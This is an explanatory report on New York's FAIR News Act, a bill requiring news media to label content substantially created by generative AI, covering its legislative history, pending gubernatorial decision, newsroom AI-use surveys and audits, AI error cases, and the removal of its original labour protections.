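# The New York FAIR News Act: a bill to label news made with generative AI

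## What the bill is and where it stands

The New York Fundamental Artificial Intelligence Requirements in News Act, or FAIR News Act, is a bill that would require news media to tell the public when generative artificial intelligence (AI) substantially created what they publish. Written stories would carry this statement at the top of the page, and radio reports and podcasts would open with it. Content eligible for copyright registration would be exempt, and the state's Attorney General could take violators to court. Both chambers of the New York legislature passed the Senate version, S.8451-B, in June 2026. The matching Assembly version is A.8962-B. The bill still needs Governor Kathy Hochul's approval to become law. News searches up to 6 December 2026 found no report that she had signed or vetoed it, or that it had been delivered to her.

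The FAIR News Act has advanced further than any other state-level measure on AI in news media, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York's FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists*.

### The text in outline

The New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) gives the full text of the bill as passed, which is less than three pages long. The bill would add Article 48 to the General Business Law, the part of New York's statutes that governs how companies deal with the public. The article's four sections cover the legislature's reasons, the definitions, the duty to label, and enforcement.

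Generative AI means AI models that produce new text, images, audio or video resembling the data they were trained on. The bill's definition covers "self-supervised" models that imitate the patterns in their input data in order to produce synthetic content. In machine learning, "self-supervised" means that the training data already contains the correct answers, so nobody has to label them by hand. A language model, for example, trains by predicting the next word of a passage. The training software compares the prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any opening with new sentences, which is how a chatbot drafts a match report or a summary of a council meeting. A spam filter is also AI, but it is not generative because it only sorts messages.

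The Attorney General, New York's elected chief law officer, is the only official who would enforce the bill. The Attorney General would ask a judge for an injunction, an order to stop the violation. The judge could add a penalty of $1,000 for a first offense and $5,000 for each later one.

### From introduction to passage

A bill must pass both New York's 63-member Senate and its 150-member Assembly in the same wording. Usually a senator and an Assembly member each introduce a copy, and the two copies go through committees at the same time. Senator Patricia Fahy, a Democrat from Albany, introduced the Senate copy of the FAIR News Act on 7 July 2025. Assemblymember Nily Rozic, a Democrat from New York City, introduced the Assembly copy on 13 August. It went to the Assembly's Committee on Consumer Affairs and Protection, which Rozic chairs.

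Each version of a bill is called a print. The original print has only a number, and whenever a sponsor amends the text, the legislature reprints it with the next letter, so S.8451 became S.8451-A and then S.8451-B. The Senate and the Assembly letter their prints separately, and this bill's A print in one chamber is months older than the A print in the other.

The dates below come mainly from two websites that track legislation, FastDemocracy and Plural Policy, which both list the bill as *Enacts the New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act*.

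| Date | Senate copy (S.8451) | Assembly copy (A.8962) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 July 2025 | Fahy introduces it; it goes to the Rules Committee | |
| 13 August 2025 | | Rozic introduces it; it goes to Consumer Affairs and Protection |
| 19 December 2025 | | A print |
| 7 January 2026 | It moves to the Internet and Technology Committee | |
| 28 May 2026 | A print | |
| 29 May 2026 | | B print |
| 1 June 2026 | B print | |
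| 3 June 2026 | It leaves committee for the floor calendar | |
| 4 June 2026 | The Senate passes it and sends it to the Assembly | |
| 5 June 2026 | The Assembly passes it and returns it to the Senate | The Assembly sets this copy aside in favor of the Senate's |

The public campaign began on 2 February 2026, when the sponsors issued a press release, the New York State Senate's *Fahy, Rozic Introduce NY FAIR NEWS Act to Protect Journalists* (2026). Despite the word "introduce", both copies of the bill had already been on file for months. The version Fahy and Rozic were promoting also contained duties toward newsroom staff, which the legislature deleted before passage. The final wording reached the Senate only three days before the vote there, so descriptions of the bill from February or March refer to an earlier text.

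The Senate passed the bill on 4 June 2026, with 53 votes in favor, 7 against, one senator absent and two excused (New York State Senate, 2026). The official record lists the bill under the session of 4 June but prints 5 June beside the entry, which appears to be the date of the bill's latest status and not of the vote. *Senator Gallivan's Votes for June 3 & 4, 2026* (Ranney, 2026), a page dated 4 June, already includes S.8451-B among the bills the Senate had approved.

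The Assembly passed the bill 130 to 1 the next day. It first substituted the Senate's copy for Rozic's, a routine step that ensures both chambers vote on the same text. The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026), a local newspaper story, reports the count and names one of the seven senators who voted no, Republican George Borrello. Republicans were divided on the bill. Two of the party's Assembly members from Borrello's part of the state, Andrew Molitor and Joe Sempolinski, voted yes, and the 18 Senate sponsors listed in BillTrack50's *NY S08451* include one Republican, Anthony Palumbo.

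The sponsors announced the bill's passage on 8 June in the New York State Assembly's *New York Legislature Passes Landmark Bill to Disclose AI-Generated News*, which lists many union supporters. They include the state branch of the AFL-CIO (the main American federation of unions), the Writers Guild of America East, the NewsGuild of New York and SAG-AFTRA, which represents broadcast journalists as well as actors. Several of their leaders urged Hochul to sign the bill. Manfredi (2026) reported the passage a day later in *New York Passes Legislation Requiring AI Disclosures in News Content*, whose headline could make a hurried reader think the requirement was already in force.

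### From passage to law

After both chambers pass a bill, the legislature must deliver it to the governor, which in New York can take half a year, mostly because of custom. *The Bill Passed* (2023), a guide by the open-government advocacy group Reinvent Albany, explains that the legislature passes far too many bills for the governor's lawyers to review at once, so by an old informal agreement the governor "calls up" bills in batches as her staff finish reviewing them. Simple bills tend to go first and contentious ones last, some as late as New Year's Eve. The Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Hochul signs more bills into law as year ends* (2025) gives a similar account and adds that legally complex bills from outside the governor's own agenda often wait longest.

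The chamber that first passed a bill controls its delivery to the governor. For the FAIR News Act, that is the Senate. According to Reinvent Albany, Senate rules require delivery within 45 days of the bill's return unless the sponsoring senator asks for a hold. Sponsors normally ask for one and lift it when the governor is ready. The Assembly returned this bill on 5 June, so without a hold it would have reached Hochul by about 20 July. In early September, BillTrack50 still showed the return to the Senate as the last action, which suggests that Fahy asked for a hold.

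Once a bill arrives, the governor has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. If she does neither, it becomes law without her signature. Two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto, according to *Gov Hochul has a busy week* (2023) from WAMC, Albany's public radio station. That would take 42 senators and 100 Assembly members, and the FAIR News Act received more votes than that in both chambers in June.

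For bills that arrive from 22 to 31 December, the governor has thirty days instead of ten, again not counting Sundays, and the bill dies if she does not act, which is called a pocket veto. Reinvent Albany doubts that pocket vetoes are constitutional, because the state constitution ties the thirty days to the legislature's final adjournment and the legislature has not formally adjourned since the 1970s. But the group found no case in which lawmakers had challenged a pocket veto in court, and it presents its dates as a reading of past practice, not as settled law.

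A bill must reach the governor by the end of the year, and one delivered on 31 December 2026 could wait for her decision until 4 February 2027. Reporters usually give her deadline as the end of the year, which is close enough for most bills because she generally finishes acting on them in December.

### The position in early December 2026

The most recent dated document that lists the FAIR News Act as pending is the New York Public Interest Research Group's *With Election in Rear View Mirror, Governor Hochul Must Decide the Fate* (2026), dated 4 November 2026, the day after the state election. The group counted 388 bills still awaiting Hochul's decision, out of 759 that had passed both chambers that year, and named the FAIR News Act among about a dozen that she should approve. Because just over half of the year's bills were still waiting, the wait up to that point is very little evidence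 of her intentions.

Hochul then took up a batch of 61 bills. *Senate Dems pick new deputy, lift leadership caps* (Clark, 2026) reported on 16 November that her decisions were due by the day before Thanksgiving. A week later she had finished, with 40 signatures and 21 vetoes, her first vetoes of the year (Clark, 2026, *Full list*). News coverage of the batch does not link the FAIR News Act to it. That is weaker evidence than an official entry would be, since reporters single out only a few bills from a batch of that size. Still, it would be odd for everyone to miss a decision on a bill with this many unions behind it.

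One of the 21 vetoes could be mistaken for a veto of this bill. On 20 November Hochul rejected a measure that would have required generative AI systems to display a notice that their output may be inaccurate. Its sponsors were Assemblymember Clyde Vanel and Senator Kristen Gonzalez (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). That measure would have applied to companies that run chatbots and similar systems, whereas the FAIR News Act applies to news media that publish their output. The veto has no procedural effect on the FAIR News Act, but Hochul's free-speech objections to the warning notice may affect how she sees a label for news.

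A delivery to Governor Hochul late in December would not in itself be a sign of trouble. The RAISE Act, New York's law on the most capable AI models, passed the legislature in June 2025 and did not reach her until 9 December, according to JD Supra's *New York Governor Signs Four AI-Related Bills; Vetoes Health Data Privacy Bill*. She signed it after negotiating chapter amendments, changes the legislature agrees to pass the following year in return for the governor's signature.

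### When the rule would take effect

The FAIR News Act would take effect on the sixtieth day after it becomes law. If Hochul signed it on 31 December 2026, news media would have to start labeling on 1 March 2027. The sixty-day period dates from the original version of July 2025, which required much more of employers than the bill does now. The passed version has no phase-in for small publishers, and it does not require the Attorney General to issue regulations or guidance first. A newsroom would have about two months to work out which of its output counts as "substantially" created by generative AI, a term the bill does not define.

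## How newsrooms use generative AI, and how much of it readers are told about

The FAIR News Act begins with the legislature's stated reasons for the rule. In the New York State Senate's text, the legislature finds "ample evidence" that content made by generative AI contains falsehoods and plagiarizes, because it draws on original sources without permission or proper citation. The legislature adds that such content may look professional to a lay observer. These findings are about generative AI in general, but the bill regulates only news media, so how well they support the bill depends on how newsrooms use the technology.

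### From transcripts to whole articles

The most common uses of AI in newsrooms involve little or no new writing. The most detailed breakdown by task comes from the Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms*, a survey of 1,004 British journalists conducted between August and November 2024.

| Task | UK journalists who use AI for it at least monthly |
|---|---|
| Transcription or captioning | 49% |
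| Translation | 33% |
| Grammar checking or copy-editing | 30% |
| Story research | 22% |
| Parts of articles, such as headlines | 16% |
| Fact-checking or assessing sources | 12% |
| First drafts of articles | 10% |
| Still images | 6% |
| Audio | 4% |
| Video | 2% |

The survey's definition of AI included older, rule-based automation, so some of this use is not generative. The figures are also two years old, and adoption has grown since. In a survey of nearly 1,900 journalists by Cision, which sells public-relations software, 21% said they used no AI tools, down from 33% a year earlier (Abramo, 2026, *Journalists using AI to save time but don't want AI-generated pitches*). Muck Rack, a rival company, put the share of journalists using at least one AI tool at 82% in 2026, up from 77%, according to Media Minute's *Tool Of The Trade*.

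These totals count any use at all. The leading uses in Cision's survey were brainstorming (48%), research and fact-checking (43%), and transcribing or summarizing interviews (41%). The figure for local television is similarly broad. *AI and OTT use up, NextGen TV use drops* (2025), a survey by RTDNA, the American association of broadcast news directors, found that 32.6% of television news directors said they were "doing something" with AI. According to NewsLab, that can mean anything from basic transcription to exploring tools for translation.

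Synthetic images and audio are harder to count. In Digiday's *How publishers from Dow Jones and Business Insider to People Inc*, 53% of respondents said their companies used AI to generate multimedia, far above the single-digit figures in the British survey. But the Reuters Institute asked about individuals' use, while Digiday asked about companies, so a respondent could answer yes if just one team at the company made AI podcasts.

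A few newsrooms have gone further and let AI write articles. The Pew Research Center reports that the Plain Dealer in Cleveland uses AI to draft stories, and that its editor disclosed that an applicant had withdrawn from a fellowship after learning the job involved using an AI writing tool rather than writing. In September 2026, a journalist accused Cleveland.com, the Plain Dealer's online home, of running an article from its AI "Express Desk" under her byline without her knowledge, according to *Journalist Accuses Ohio's Main Newspaper* (Dupré, 2026). A month later, *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* (Waugh, 2026) described a business news site where one person was publishing more than 50 stories a day.

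### The audit of American newspapers

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) made the best measurement so far of AI text that readers are not told about, in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They examined published articles, whereas surveys depend on what journalists are willing to admit. They collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers put online between 15 June and 15 September 2025. About twice a week, their software checked each paper's RSS feed, a machine-readable list of new articles, and downloaded up to 50 recent ones.

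The team then ran every article through Pangram, a commercial AI detector that is itself a language model. Pangram divides a text into segments, estimates the likelihood that AI wrote each one, and combines the estimates to label the whole article human-written, AI-generated or mixed. "Mixed" means that some segments look human-written and others look AI-generated.

Pangram labeled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, or 9.1% in total. That is far below the share on the web as a whole. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), the firm Graphite ran a random sample of web articles through Pangram and two other detectors and found that about half of the new ones were written mainly by AI.

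AI use varies widely between newspapers. Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles at papers with a print circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. A minority of the small papers account for much of the use among them. The average small paper had 8.5% of its articles flagged, but the median was 2.9%. Rates also differ by owner. Maryland Today's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed* gives rates of 20.9% for the Boone chain, 13.4% for Advance Publications, which owns Cleveland.com, and below 1% for the Hearst Corporation's newspapers.

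Weather had the highest rate of AI use of any topic, at 27.7%, and Advance used AI for 81% of its weather reports. Some of that is routine, and Advance discloses it. The rate was also high for science and technology (16.1%) and health (11.7%), and lower for crime and law (5.2%). Articles in languages other than English, most of them in Spanish, had a rate of 31%. Russell and colleagues translated 300 English articles into twelve languages to check whether machine translation could explain this. Translation mostly lowered the AI scores, so it is probably not the main cause.

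At the largest papers, AI shows up mainly on the opinion pages. In the summer of 2025, Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, compared with 0.7% of their other articles. Most writers of the flagged opinion pieces were guests, including politicians and executives. The regular columnists had almost no flagged pieces.

#### How much of it newspapers disclosed

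To measure disclosure, Russell and colleagues took 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and looked for any statement about AI. Seven of the articles (3.5%) contained one. The researchers also searched the newspapers' websites for AI policies. Twelve papers had a public policy that allowed AI, two had one that prohibited it, and the other 186 had no public policy.

The team also followed ten reporters, nine of them veterans, whose recent work Pangram had flagged several times. Pangram flagged almost none of their articles from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but 40% of those from 2025. None of the ten told readers that they used AI. The researchers chose these reporters because they were heavy users, so the 40% shows how extensive AI use can become but is little guide to reporters in general.

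#### How far to trust the numbers

Pangram rarely flags human writing as AI-generated. Its makers report a false alarm on about one human-written news article in 100,000. The rate was higher in the audit, where Pangram flagged 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces published before ChatGPT existed, or 0.1%. At that rate, about two of the 200 flagged articles in the disclosure sample would be human work. The New York Post and the Michigan Daily, a student paper, both prohibit AI and both had an article in the sample, but one flag cannot establish that either paper broke its own rule.

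A second detector, GPTZero, agreed with Pangram on 98% of the articles Pangram called human but only 78% of those it called AI-generated. Russell and colleagues attribute most of that gap to differences in how the two programs treat mixed text. Several of the paper's authors work for Pangram, the company whose detector the study relies on. The sample also leaves out print-only papers and most sites without an RSS feed.

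The main limitation for the bill's purposes is that a detector cannot show how an article was written. A mixed article may be a reporter's own story with a paragraph that ChatGPT polished, or an AI draft to which the reporter added real quotations. AI text can also come from a source. Among articles that Pangram classified as human-written and that had long quotations, 3.4% contained a quotation it attributed to AI. The 9.1% therefore does not estimate how many articles would need a label. The 5.2% that Pangram classified as AI-generated comes closer to what "substantially created" suggests, although the copyright exemption could cover many of those too.

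The researchers have continued the project online as the AI News Audit (2025). In June 2026, they added articles published up to the 12th and re-scored the whole collection with a newer version of Pangram. They did not announce a new overall share, so the summer 2025 figure is still the one to cite. It may well be too low by now, given how quickly journalists have taken up AI.

### Errors in AI-written news

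The audit is also the most direct test of the legislature's claim about falsehoods. Russell and colleagues checked the facts in 100 articles that Pangram had labeled AI-generated and 100 it had labeled human-written. They found at least one false claim in 41 of the AI-generated articles and in 5 of the human ones. When a language model produces a fluent statement with no basis in fact or in the source material, researchers call it a hallucination. One article about a newspaper's own history stated that the paper was printed five days a week, when it was printed twice a week. Another quoted a local official using words that do not appear in the meeting transcript.

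This result strongly supports the legislature, though part of the gap may reflect thin staffing, because AI-generated articles come disproportionately from small papers with fewer editors to check them. Staffing is unlikely to explain a difference of 41 to 5. The researchers left mixed articles out of the comparison, so the result does not apply to them.

On 18 May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times distributed a special section on summer activities that recommended 15 books. Ten of them did not exist, although the list credited them to real novelists such as Isabel Allende. King Features, a Hearst company that sells ready-made content to newspapers, supplied the section, and the Philadelphia Inquirer carried it too. The freelancer who compiled the list had asked an AI for titles and not checked them. No editor at the Sun-Times reviewed the section before it went out, and readers discovered the mistake.

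The Sun-Times could not have labeled the book list, because it did not know that AI was involved. The bill might still have helped, because it applies even when a publisher does not know how content was made, and so would give newspapers a reason to ask their suppliers about AI. An editor who learned that AI was used might have checked whether the books existed. Readers would not have learned from a label alone that two-thirds of them did not.

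Someone using the false name "Margaux Blanchard" sold articles to several publications as a freelance journalist, and Wired and Business Insider later took theirs down as apparent AI work. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Wired was alerted when the invoice details did not match the name. The nonprofit Mississippi Free Press later caught the fake author of an AI-written column in the same way. A labeling rule would probably not have prevented either case, because a person who invents an identity to sell an article is unlikely to disclose that AI wrote it. Nor would the rule have exposed the deception, since the editors were deceived too.

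Tobitt also describes how the New York Times published an AI-generated summary of the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as if it were a quotation from him. Although the error was serious, the bill would not have required a label, because one invented quotation does not make an article "substantially" AI-created.

The bill fits an experiment at the Daily Beast much better, because the publisher knew exactly what AI had written and could have labeled every item. Arana (2026), in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*, reports that the site tried using AI to write "cheats", its 150-word news summaries, and that an error got through despite safeguards. A label would have given readers a reason for caution, but the mistake would still have reached them.

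### Errors by AI assistants

There is much more evidence about AI assistants such as ChatGPT, which people increasingly ask about the news. The best-known study is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, carried out with the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*. Attributions were missing, misleading or incorrect in 31% of answers, and 20% contained major inaccuracies. Gemini did worst by far, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. Results had improved somewhat since a smaller BBC study earlier that year.

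Chatbots did better in a newer test. In the summer of 2026, NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested six chatbots and four search engines with 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot caught the falsehood. Overall, the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*). Rejecting a false premise is a narrower skill than answering any question about the news, so comparing the two studies does not measure progress on the same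 task.

Neither study measures errors by newsrooms. An assistant has to find its own sources, and its answer goes straight to the user. A reporter who uses AI to turn notes into a draft has already chosen the sources, and an editor can correct the draft before publication. The 45% therefore should not be taken as the error rate of AI-assisted journalism, especially since sourcing was the most common fault. It does show what happens when no one checks the output, and the 41 faulty articles in the American audit suggest that some newsrooms do little checking.

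### Plagiarism

The legislature's claim about plagiarism is its weakest factual claim, partly because the wording doesn't separate two complaints. One is that AI companies train their models on news articles without permission. Publishers are suing over this. One of them, Advance, has sued the AI company Cohere while its own papers publish AI-generated articles. Labeling news stories would not settle this dispute, which is between publishers and AI developers.

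The other complaint is that AI-written articles copy the work of other journalists. Russell and colleagues looked for articles that duplicated or closely resembled others in their collection, but they did not test for plagiarism. Pangram labeled 3.1% of the exact copies AI-generated, compared with 14.3% of the near-copies with different wording. The higher rate among near-copies could mean that some newsrooms ask chatbots to rewrite their competitors' stories. It could also mean that a chain rewords its own articles for its sister papers, or that several papers work from the same press release, neither of which is plagiarism in the usual sense. The result is a good reason to investigate further, but it is not the "ample evidence" that the legislature describes.

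Assistants do have a documented problem with attribution, which affects newspapers financially. *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026), a Canadian project unrelated to the American one, points out that the sources an assistant cites help determine which news organizations get readers. But again, this is a fault of the assistants, not of newsrooms.

### Whether readers can tell

The legislature's claim about the lay observer has stronger support. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 76% of Americans said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether text, pictures and videos were AI-generated, but only 12% were extremely or very confident that they could. Those figures measure confidence rather than ability, but Russell and colleagues cite experiments in which people rarely recognized AI text without training or cues. They also cite one exception from their own earlier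 work, which found that people who often use ChatGPT for writing are good at spotting its output. As AI use spreads, a larger share of readers may have that kind of experience, although the models are changing too.

Professional editors bought the Blanchard articles without noticing that they were made with AI, which is perhaps the most persuasive evidence that ordinary readers have little chance of noticing. The University of Maryland's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed* quotes Mohit Iyyer, who co-wrote the audit, making the same point about readers of both news and opinion: "you generally don't have a way to know".

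### Voluntary policies

Newsrooms began writing their own AI rules soon after ChatGPT appeared. By the summer of 2023, Reuters, the Guardian and the Canadian broadcaster CBC had published guidelines, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative, and many others have followed. In the British survey by the Reuters Institute, 60% of journalists said their main outlet had guidelines on at least one AI issue. Fewer said the guidelines covered human oversight (44%) or transparency (42%), and only 32% said their outlet offered training. Small American papers seem to lag well behind, judging by the 186 papers in the audit's sample that had no public policy.

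Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, a journalists' union that supports the bill, argues that such policies mean little without outside pressure. Newsrooms "can change them at will, and they're not enforceable", he told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative. In *New York's FAIR News Act*, written for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Purnell (2026) argues instead that major publishers' dependence on their readers' trust gives them a stronger incentive to use AI well than any state mandate could.

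Both positions have some merit. Publishers do sometimes enforce their policies. Tobitt reports that the Australian site Crikey withdrew a series of articles because the writer had used ChatGPT in editing, against the site's strict rules. But publishers and readers can respond only to AI use they know about. Only 7 of 200 flagged articles disclosed it, which leaves readers little basis for the market pressure that Purnell relies on. Purnell's strongest objections concern duties toward staff that the legislature later deleted from the bill.

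Newsrooms can also loosen their policies. In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal told opinion writers that they could use AI to write their pieces without disclosing it, according to *Top WSJ Editor Approves AI-Assisted Writing* (Dupré, 2026). The bill could still require a label on pieces that AI had substantially created and that did not qualify for the copyright exemption. But Schleuss goes too far in saying that the bill would hold newsrooms to their existing policies. It would require only the label, so a publisher that had promised human review of every AI draft could still drop that promise unless a union contract prevented it.

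## How a newsroom labour bill became a labelling bill

The FAIR News Act began as a bill about newsroom working conditions as much as labels. The original version of July 2025 would have given news companies six duties. The sponsors cut five of them about a week before the bill passed, although unions had campaigned for the longer text since February.

### The six original duties

Section 1152 of the original bill, which the New York State Senate printed in full, required news media employers to "fully disclose to workers when and how" they used any generative AI tool to create content, including recordings and transcripts. They also had to describe each system and summarize its purpose. The section set no minimum amount of AI use for this duty to apply. A similar rule in Ohio would have given the Cleveland.com journalist who found an AI article under her byline a legal right to know how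 her employer was using the technology.

Section 1153, which covered the public label, already had its final wording, including the copyright exemption, so the exemption was not added later as a concession to publishers.

Under section 1154, if generative AI created content "in whole or in material part", a person with authority to approve, reject or change it had to review it before publication. Of the six duties, this one dealt most directly with errors. It set no standard for the review, so an editor who skimmed an article might have complied. But someone at the Chicago Sun-Times would at least have had to look at the summer section with the invented books. The scope of section 1154 was also unclear. It referred to content published "with the disclosure" that section 1153 required, so a court could have ruled that articles exempt from the label were exempt from review too.

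Section 1155 covered both AI training and jobs. It barred employers from letting anyone train generative AI on a journalist's work without notice, consent and "an opportunity to bargain over appropriate remuneration", and from penalizing a journalist who refused. Publishers' licensing deals with AI companies had already caused disputes over this. After The Atlantic announced a deal with OpenAI in May 2024, dozens of its unionized staff signed a letter of protest, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

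The job protections were the strictest part of the bill. The use of generative AI could not result in anyone's dismissal or displacement, a cut to regular hours, wages or benefits, or the "transfer of existing duties and functions" that employees had previously performed. Read literally, the last restriction would have prohibited a newsroom from giving interview transcription to a generative AI tool if its reporters had always done it themselves, even if nobody lost any pay. Transcription is the most common use of AI among British journalists, so the clause would have affected much more than layoffs. Section 1155 also stated that AI could not diminish workers' rights under existing union contracts.

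The last duty was to protect sources. The bill would have amended section 79-h of the Civil Rights Law, New York's shield law, which lets journalists refuse to reveal confidential sources in court. Employers would have had to set up safeguards for sources and confidential material that AI technology could access. A reporter who pastes a leaked document into a chatbot, for example, may be sending it to another company's servers. The bill let employers decide what the safeguards should be.

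The original had no enforcement section. It named no official who could act on a violation, and it set no penalty.

### What the amendments changed

The New York State Assembly's first print, *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in news act* (2025), contained the same duties but would have taken effect after 90 days instead of 60. The Assembly's A print of December 2025 was still the long version. The Assembly's *A08962 Summary* lists it as the same as the original Senate bill, including the workplace protections and the change to the shield law.

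The A print, which the New York State Senate issued on 28 May 2026, kept the findings and the labelling requirement but removed everything else the original bill required of news companies. It also kept a long definition of "automated employment decision-making tool", though the term no longer appeared anywhere else in the bill, which suggests that the drafters were in a hurry.

A day later, the Assembly's B print made the same cuts, dropped the stray definition and added an enforcement section with powers for the Attorney General. The Senate's B print of 1 June has the same provisions. These powers therefore entered the bill in the last week before it passed, first in the Assembly.

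| Provision | Long version (S.8451, A.8962 and A.8962-A) | Senate A print (S.8451-A) | Passed version (S.8451-B, matching A.8962-B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding on preserving "human news work" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public label, with copyright exemption | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disclosure of AI use to staff | Yes | No | No |
| Human review before publication | Yes | No | No |
| Consent and bargaining over AI training | Yes | No | No |
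| Limits on replacing workers | Yes | No | No |
| Safeguards for sources | Yes | No | No |
| Enforcement by the Attorney General | No | No | Yes |

Assembly and Senate prints with the same letter can have different text, which makes them easy to confuse. A.8962-A is the long bill, while S.8451-A is a short one. Some reporters got the contents wrong. Hoodline's *Albany Targets ‘Robot Reporters’ As New York Moves To Out AI* (2026), published on 9 June, wrongly said the passed bill included human review, which the sponsors had deleted. The story carries an "AI Assisted" icon, but a person working from the sponsors' older press releases could easily have made the same mistake.

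The findings also seem written for the longer bill. In the passed text, the New York State Senate still declares "a strong interest in the preservation of human news work" and an urgent need to stop companies from using AI at the expense of journalists, but the bill does not protect anyone's job, hours or pay. A newspaper could dismiss its reporters, publish AI articles in their place and comply by labeling any that were not exempt.

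The label might still protect jobs indirectly, if readers avoided labeled stories or publishers used less AI so they would not have to print it. Elle Toussi, interim head of the Freelancers Union, made a related argument in the announcement of the bill's passage, saying that freelancers deserve a market in which companies cannot replace their labor with AI "away from the public eye". Whether preserving jobs can justify a label in court is a constitutional question.

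### What the unions asked for

The unions made their case to lawmakers in a packet of memos, the Writers Guild of America East's *Memorandum in Support*. All of the memos describe the longer bill. The Writers Guilds of America East and West, SAG-AFTRA, the Directors Guild of America and the state AFL-CIO took part, as did the NewsGuild, which has more than 27,000 members in the United States and Canada, and its New York local, which has nearly 6,000. The packet also includes memos from 22 bargaining units (groups of employees that a union represents together), which range from five people at The Root to 427 at Hearst Magazines.

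Those 22 memos are nearly identical. Each lists the same "ground floor of basic protections": disclosure of AI use to workers, disclaimers for the public and human editorial oversight. Only the disclaimers were in the bill that passed.

Eleven of the 22 units said they had already won some AI safeguards in their own contracts. The Communications Workers of America's District 1, which covers New York, gave the fullest explanation of why they wanted a law as well. It wrote that employers often resist AI clauses, and that a law would set a minimum for all workers that unions could then build on. It cited Business Insider, which had announced mass layoffs of unionized staff while promising to embrace AI.

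The Freelancers Union pointed out that most freelancers have no union contract to protect them. The original bill may not have protected them either, because it gave rights to "news media workers" without defining the term. A court would have had to decide whether the term covered freelancers.

The memos supporting the bill did not always describe it accurately. The joint memo described a right to "opt-out" of AI training, but the bill required consent, a stronger protection. The NewsGuild's memo said that any published news content made with AI would need a disclaimer, omitting the bill's qualifier "substantially" and its copyright exemption.

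The campaign for the longer bill continued until shortly before the cuts. At a rally in the state Capitol on 6 May, Rozic said that the bill "safeguards against worker displacement", according to the Writers Guild of America East's *WGAE, SAG-AFTRA, DGA & NewsGuild Rally Albany* (2026). That month, NABET-CWA's *NewsGuild-CWA Supports NY FAIR News Act to Regulate AI in Journalism* singled out the bill's job protections and its "human-in-the-loop" requirements, which require a person to oversee what the AI produces, as matching the union's own demands. Both provisions had been removed from the bill by the end of May.

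None of the union leaders complained about this when the bill passed. In the coalition's statement of 8 June, published by the Writers Guild of America East, the state AFL-CIO's president, Mario Cilento, praised the bill for "ensuring oversight", repeating a sentence from the May rally almost word for word. Susan DeCarava, president of the NewsGuild of New York, was more measured and called the bill "a first legislative step" toward holding media companies accountable. The next day she called it "an important first step in our push for News Not Slop", the union's national campaign on AI (The NewsGuild of New York, 2026). Neither statement gives the sponsors' reason for removing the staff provisions.

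### The broadcasters' part in the cuts

The clearest evidence on how the bill shrank comes from its opponents. Before the amendments, the New York State Broadcasters Association's *NY Legislation Impacts Station AI Use* listed five objections on behalf of the state's radio and television stations:

- Stations would have to renegotiate the right to train their own AI systems on their own content, which the association said conflicted with federal copyright law.
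- The definitions were so broad that nearly everything on air might need a label.
- The human-review rule would violate the First Amendment by preventing stations from broadcasting unreviewed AI content.
- Spoken labels would drive radio advertisers to other platforms.
- A station that adopted AI might be unable to adjust its workforce.

The copyright objection has some merit, because an employer normally owns the copyright in its staff's work, and the training clause would have let them veto one use of that work. The association also said it was meeting members of both chambers and hoped to negotiate changes.

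The final text resolved three of the five objections, those about training, human review and the workforce, but not the two about labels, because the label's wording never changed. After passage, the New York State Broadcasters Association's *NY Legislative Update* confirmed that the "onerous provisions" were no longer in the bill.

This makes it likely that industry lobbying influenced the cuts, but the evidence is circumstantial. The association does not claim to have written the amendments or describe any bargain with the sponsors. The sponsors also dropped two provisions that were not on the association's list, the disclosure to staff and the safeguards for sources. The association still opposes the shortened bill, even though it expects the copyright exemption to leave the label with little practical effect, and it helped form a coalition of news organizations against the bill. In early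 June, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative, industry groups wrote to the Assembly's Speaker, Carl Heastie, urging him to oppose it too.

Legal caution may also have motivated the cuts. The announcement that the bill had passed called it "legally sound", and a label is easier to defend in court than a rule about how editors must do their work. The cuts may also have helped the bill pass by wide margins.

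### What unions have won in contracts

Without the staff provisions, a journalist in New York who wants a say in how an employer uses AI still depends mainly on a union contract. More than three dozen union contracts now contain language on AI, according to NewsGuild-CWA's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI*.

The strongest clauses resemble the job protections deleted from the bill. At The New Republic, staff may use generative AI as a "complementary tool" but not as the primary means of creating editorial work. The magazine may not use AI to lay off union-represented staff, cut their pay or fill vacant positions. ABC News agreed in early 2025 not to lay off current employees because of generative AI, the Columbia Journalism Review reported. ABC must also tell the union before it brings AI systems into the newsroom, and negotiate over their effects.

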